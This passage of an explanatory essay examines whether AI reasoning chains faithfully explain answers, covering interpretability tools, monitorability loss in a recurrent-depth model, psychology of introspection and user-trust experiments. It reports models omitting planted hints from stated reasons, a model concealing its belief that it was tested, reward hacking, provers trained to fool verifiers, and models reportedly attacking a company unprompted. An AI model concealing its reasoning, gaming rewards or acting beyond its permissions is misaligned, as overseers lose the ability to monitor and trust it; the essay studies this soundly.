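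The title is harsher than some of the findings. Passages in which a model backtracked or reported a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift, so they were not usually for show. Reasons written after a model has settled on an answer can still be good reasons. A long, careful-looking chain reveals little about how the model reached its answer to an easy question, but more when the question is hard. METR's finding that models had to write out their use of complicated clues is consistent with this.

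### Where interpretability stands

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues called their results "exciting evidence that we can rise to meet" the challenge of understanding AI. By the end of 2026, both Anthropic's interpretability team and Google DeepMind's had moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure its progress. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both teams still think looking inside models is worthwhile, but they have postponed a complete account of how a network works.

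Some newer tools come close to what Altman described. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation pattern in words and a second copy to reconstruct the pattern from that description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

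A language model also writes these descriptions, and the training does not directly reward accuracy or readability. Readers therefore have some of the same reasons to doubt them as to doubt a model's account of itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by independent methods, which an ordinary user could not do.

Other tools are meant for narrower questions. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that probes can detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting credit for a task by cheating). In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary improvements to a "lens" for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training an AI system on large numbers of experiments so that it can answer questions about another model,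 such as whether a chain of thought contributes to an answer or justifies one "already settled on".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is less hopeful about a full explanation. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) compares the study of AI systems with neuroscience. Researchers can discover small mechanisms, but the system's overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". Altman had used the brain to argue that people can manage without such a description because they can ask for reasons. The essay gives grounds for doubting that those reasons will remain available.

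### Reasoning that never becomes words

An ordinary language model passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers for each fragment of text it writes. This limits how much it can work out before writing something down. A chain of thought gets around the limit by giving the model notes to work from, so models tend to write out readable intermediate steps when they solve hard problems.

Recurrent depth lets a model do more processing without writing notes. The model sends its activations through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next fragment of text. If a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 four times, each fragment gets 120 layers' worth of processing instead of 60. If "the steps from A to B" take place during those repeated passes, they exist only as numbers, and a listener has nothing to judge unless the model describes them afterwards.

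In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used this design in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, explains that the method can save computing power and that OpenAI used it for only part of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to a practical drawback for investigators. In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, and reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could learn what had happened. Other critics worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

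The critics could cite a July 2025 joint paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations warned that developers could lose the ability to read models' reasoning. They called this ability a fragile opportunity for safety. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the paper and that it asked developers to report changes of this kind.

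Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and his colleagues said they had limited repeated passes to keep the reasoning legible. He agreed that monitoring might become harder, but said this would be "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This decline does not imply worse behaviour, since OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to respect the limits its developers set. The accompanying technical report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes shorter chains that often omit or weaken the evidence a reader needs, and more chains that are empty or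 nearly empty. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, and that the reasoning it did write was more compressed.

Users are in a worse position than these reviewers because they see only summaries of the chain. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on some long tasks. If a model answers without written working and a user then asks for its reasons, the user gets an after-the-fact account, like Haiku's claim that it carried the 1.

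According to The Stack, OpenAI was confident that the new architecture had not caused the decline, which it linked to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without putting its reasoning into words. Two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki co-authored, found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Both statements can be true if OpenAI kept the number of repeated passes in Astra low enough, but the study supports the critics' fear about what would happen if a developer used more of them.

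In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the safety overview, Pachocki gives three reasons why chains of thought are becoming less reliable as evidence. First, if developers reward or punish what a chain contains, a model may learn to write what scores well. OpenAI tries to avoid this by training only on results, but that is difficult now that models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, because developers have to supervise those messages. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, as the initial training on text improves, models can do more with no written reasoning at all.

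Pachocki also explains that OpenAI hid the chains of thought in its first reasoning model mainly to protect them from this pressure. He says a chain of thought is informative partly because nobody has trained the model to make it acceptable to readers. This complicates Altman's proposal, which depends on the explanations that models give to the public. OpenAI can keep a private chain for its own monitors and train a separate explanation for users, but users would then be judging the explanation that there is less reason to consider faithful.

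Pachocki thinks these problems are "not necessarily insurmountable", and hopes to combine reading chains of thought with reading activations. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The concern persisted after OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. On 2 December, AISI warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. The next day, Lindsey gave the same concern as one reason his team had changed direction. He cited GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

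## Whether people can judge an explanation, from a person or a machine

Altman's comparison assumes that people can usually say why they think what they think. Psychologists have tested that assumption for half a century, sometimes with experiments that closely resemble the hint test.

### How well people know their own reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a study presented as a consumer survey, in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer". In the study by Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 also picked answers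 by position and gave other reasons.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising related pairs doubled the frequency of associated answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

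Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, so the results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the stocking study on different grounds, arguing that introspection should be judged on whether people can observe the process of deciding, not on whether they can identify its psychological causes. Introspection may meet that standard, but this doesn't help a listener who wants to know what produced a decision.

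In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at once, and no more than 26% by the end of the experiment. Some gave reasons that could not have applied to their real choice, such as the woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

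Three raters scored people's explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which ones were for choices the person had never made. They found no difference between these and explanations of real choices. A listener judging by how the explanations sounded would have had little chance of telling them apart.

More careful questioning can help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the card trick with 30 people. After some of the switched choices, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the participant relive the decision. The interviewer asked how the participant had chosen a face, including what they looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never asked why. People detected 80% of the switches after this interview and 33% without it.

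Many of those detections came late, when the researchers either asked whether anything had seemed odd or revealed the trick. Participants spotted 32% of the switches immediately after the long interview, compared with 10% without it. The interviewer also knew which choices involved a switch, although the researchers checked the transcripts for hints. Even someone who remembers which face she chose may be wrong about why she chose it.

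In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested people's knowledge of their own reasons more directly, in five studies with 1,144 people. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 is a perfect match. The average correlation fell only slightly when the researchers excluded people who had relied on a single attribute.

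Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The participants were more accurate than the observers, which suggests that they were not simply working out their reasons from their own behaviour. But the participants reported the mental shortcuts they had used less accurately than they reported the weights.

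These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people had in front of them and had good reason to weigh, but nobody thinks of position as a reason to prefer a stocking. People may be fairly good at reporting the considerations they weigh but poor at noticing influences they would not count as reasons.

Language models may show a similar pattern. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) tested models that had learned to give particular weights to different attributes when making decisions, and found that they could report those weights accurately. Training improved their reports, including on decisions they had not learned through training. But other models often fail to disclose a planted hint.

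### Whether AI should meet a higher standard than people

Some philosophers conclude from the psychological research that critics ask too much of AI. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to "an unrealistically high standard" because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Altman made a similar argument at Davos five years later. In later work, quoted in Peters's *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), Zerilli proposes a measurable version of the standard: an AI system's stated reasons should predict its behaviour at least as well as people's reasons predict theirs.

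Peters points out that the argument moves from the finding that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives to the much stronger claim that human decisions are never more transparent than an algorithm's. Morris and colleagues' results support this objection, since participants often reported their weights accurately. The psychology shows that a sincere and plausible human explanation can be false, but not that human explanations are generally no better than a machine's.

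Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI systems may be as transparent as people but still rejects the double standard argument. Hill argues that what matters is how safe and predictable the hidden processes are. Those behind human decisions evolved slowly, are similar across people, and have been observed for as long as people have existed. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals.

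When a colleague recommends a supplier and gives a sensible reason, she may be wrong about her own motives, but her manager knows which others to suspect, such as friendship, habit or the supplier's hospitality. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model. Hill's argument applies to ordinary decisions as well as to his main example, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which depends on disputed forecasts. He mentions the risk that AI will discriminate in new ways that people do not know to look for.

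In Altman's defense, researchers can build up a track record for a model much faster than for a person, because they can ask it the same question 200 times, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. But that record applies only to that model. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, so users who had learned how far to rely on the older model's reasoning would have had to start again.

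Peters adds that people who explain a decision tend to hold themselves to the explanation afterwards, which makes them more predictable. The guest who blamed her early start might feel obliged to come if the host moved the dinner to a Saturday, even though her reason was false. Peters argues that AI explanation systems lack this feature, and that their explanations may mislead people who expect it.

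His examples are older tools in which a second program infers which factors affected a black box's output. The black box never receives the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect what it does later. A chatbot's explanation, however, stays in the conversation and can influence what it writes next. But in a new conversation, the model may have no record of the explanation. It also has no job or reputation to lose if it acts against its stated reasons, although its developer does.

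Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only for certain kinds of situation. That seems right. Altman was right that we do not ask people for a neuron-by-neuron account, and it would be odd to reject every AI explanation for lacking one. But when we accept a person's reasons, we rely on what we know about people in general, what this person has done before, and the expectation that they will stand by what they said, as well as on whether the steps sound good.

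### How readers respond to AI explanations

Altman's proposal also depends on people being able to tell good reasoning steps from bad ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises several earlier experiments that give reasons to doubt that they can. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that users who read a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. In a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024), people who saw one response at a time rated unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones.

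Palod and colleagues ran an experiment with chains of thought. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people each saw something different alongside the answer.

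| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An after-the-fact case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the chain of thought judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, against 53.8% for people who saw only the answer and 50% for random guessing. The chain helped a little, because people who saw it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures do not support this for chains of thought.

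The conclusion fits the after-the-fact explanations somewhat better, because they increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against were the only addition that clearly improved both figures. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements.

The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The after-the-fact case did best, with 83.0% of responses favourable, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it to justify R1's answer. The chain of thought, which R1 wrote while working on the problem, did worst, with 56.5%.

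When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong. They judged only 55.8% of those answers correctly. When they found the chain unhelpful, they accepted far fewer answers and judged 66.7% correctly. These participants seem to have judged the reasoning as Altman suggested, by whether it sounded reasonable, and a favourable impression led them to accept too many answers.

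The participants were probably more careful than most users, since they had money at stake and their task was to look for errors. Altman warned that people let their guard down when a system is nearly always right. But Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that most participants could not check. Someone who can verify each step is in a much better position to judge an explanation.

### Making reasoning easier to check

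Developers can train models to write reasoning that is easier to verify. In July 2024, OpenAI published a study of this approach using grade-school math problems. The company had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. The researchers therefore trained a stronger model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, could judge. In some rounds the prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in others wrong solutions that would fool the verifier. The verifier learned to tell them apart.

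As training went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the honest solutions and less accurate at checking the deceptive ones. The improvement on honest solutions supports Altman's idea that people can assess an AI's conclusions from its stated steps, but the decline on deceptive ones shows that a model can also learn to write wrong solutions that people find harder to catch. In both cases, the training improves legibility (how easily a reader can follow an explanation). It does not make the explanation more faithful, because the model is not rewarded for describing how it found the answer.

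Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of a readable chain shows which steps influenced the answer. They measured the importance of a step by stopping the model just before it, letting the model finish from there 50 times, and counting how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's importance, which they call its advantage:

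advantage = chance of the same answer with the step − chance of the same answer without it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two lines that both read like routine self-checking, but only the second changed its chance of reaching its final answer. It first wrote that it might have "made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94% because it had found a wrong sign.

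Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, which used a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. They then asked four language models to pick out these steps from the text alone. The best model did better than random guessing, but scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

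Models trained specifically for the task did better, mainly when the original answer was wrong. In those cases, 55% to 60% of the steps they were most confident about were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% when the original answer was correct. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a solution.

The judges in this study were language models, and people might do better or worse. Most of the chains came from small models. A logically necessary step can have no measured advantage, because a capable model would have produced something equivalent anyway, so someone checking a proof still needs to read that step. But a reader who wants to know what led the model to its answer may not be able to tell from the text, even when every line is clear.

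### What users can see

Most users cannot read the full chain of thought, which OpenAI has hidden since it released o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. In the announcement, quoted in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, OpenAI said that a hidden chain would allow it to "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". The company hoped, for example, to look for signs that a model was manipulating a user.

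OpenAI's main reason for hiding o1's chains of thought was that training them to suit readers would make them less useful for monitoring, a reason Pachocki later repeated. It did not want to show users chains without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. A rival could use visible chains to train its own model. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the chains had disadvantages. To make up for these, it gave users a summary written by a model and trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the chain in its answers.

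Critics asked why OpenAI did not filter out objectionable passages and show the rest. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay written after OpenAI had released o3, argues that secrecy leaves the risks with the people who rely on the output, including lawyers, doctors and software developers. Developers who built products on o1 paid for all of its hidden reasoning and at first did not get a summary of it. The essay also says that outsiders had no tools to check whether a summary matched the hidden reasoning. It proposes full access for businesses that use AI in critical work, and enough access for researchers and regulators to do their own checks.

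By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed users R1's full chain, which proved popular. The essay credits Anthropic with doing the same. But by May 2026, according to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all giving users what appeared to be summaries, so Anthropic seems to have changed its policy. OpenAI was still using summaries when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. People who run open-weight models themselves can read the full chain.

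The difference matters most when the chain of thought acknowledges a planted hint and the answer does not, as Young often found. A good summary would include the acknowledgment, but a user who sees only the summary cannot tell whether it has left one out.
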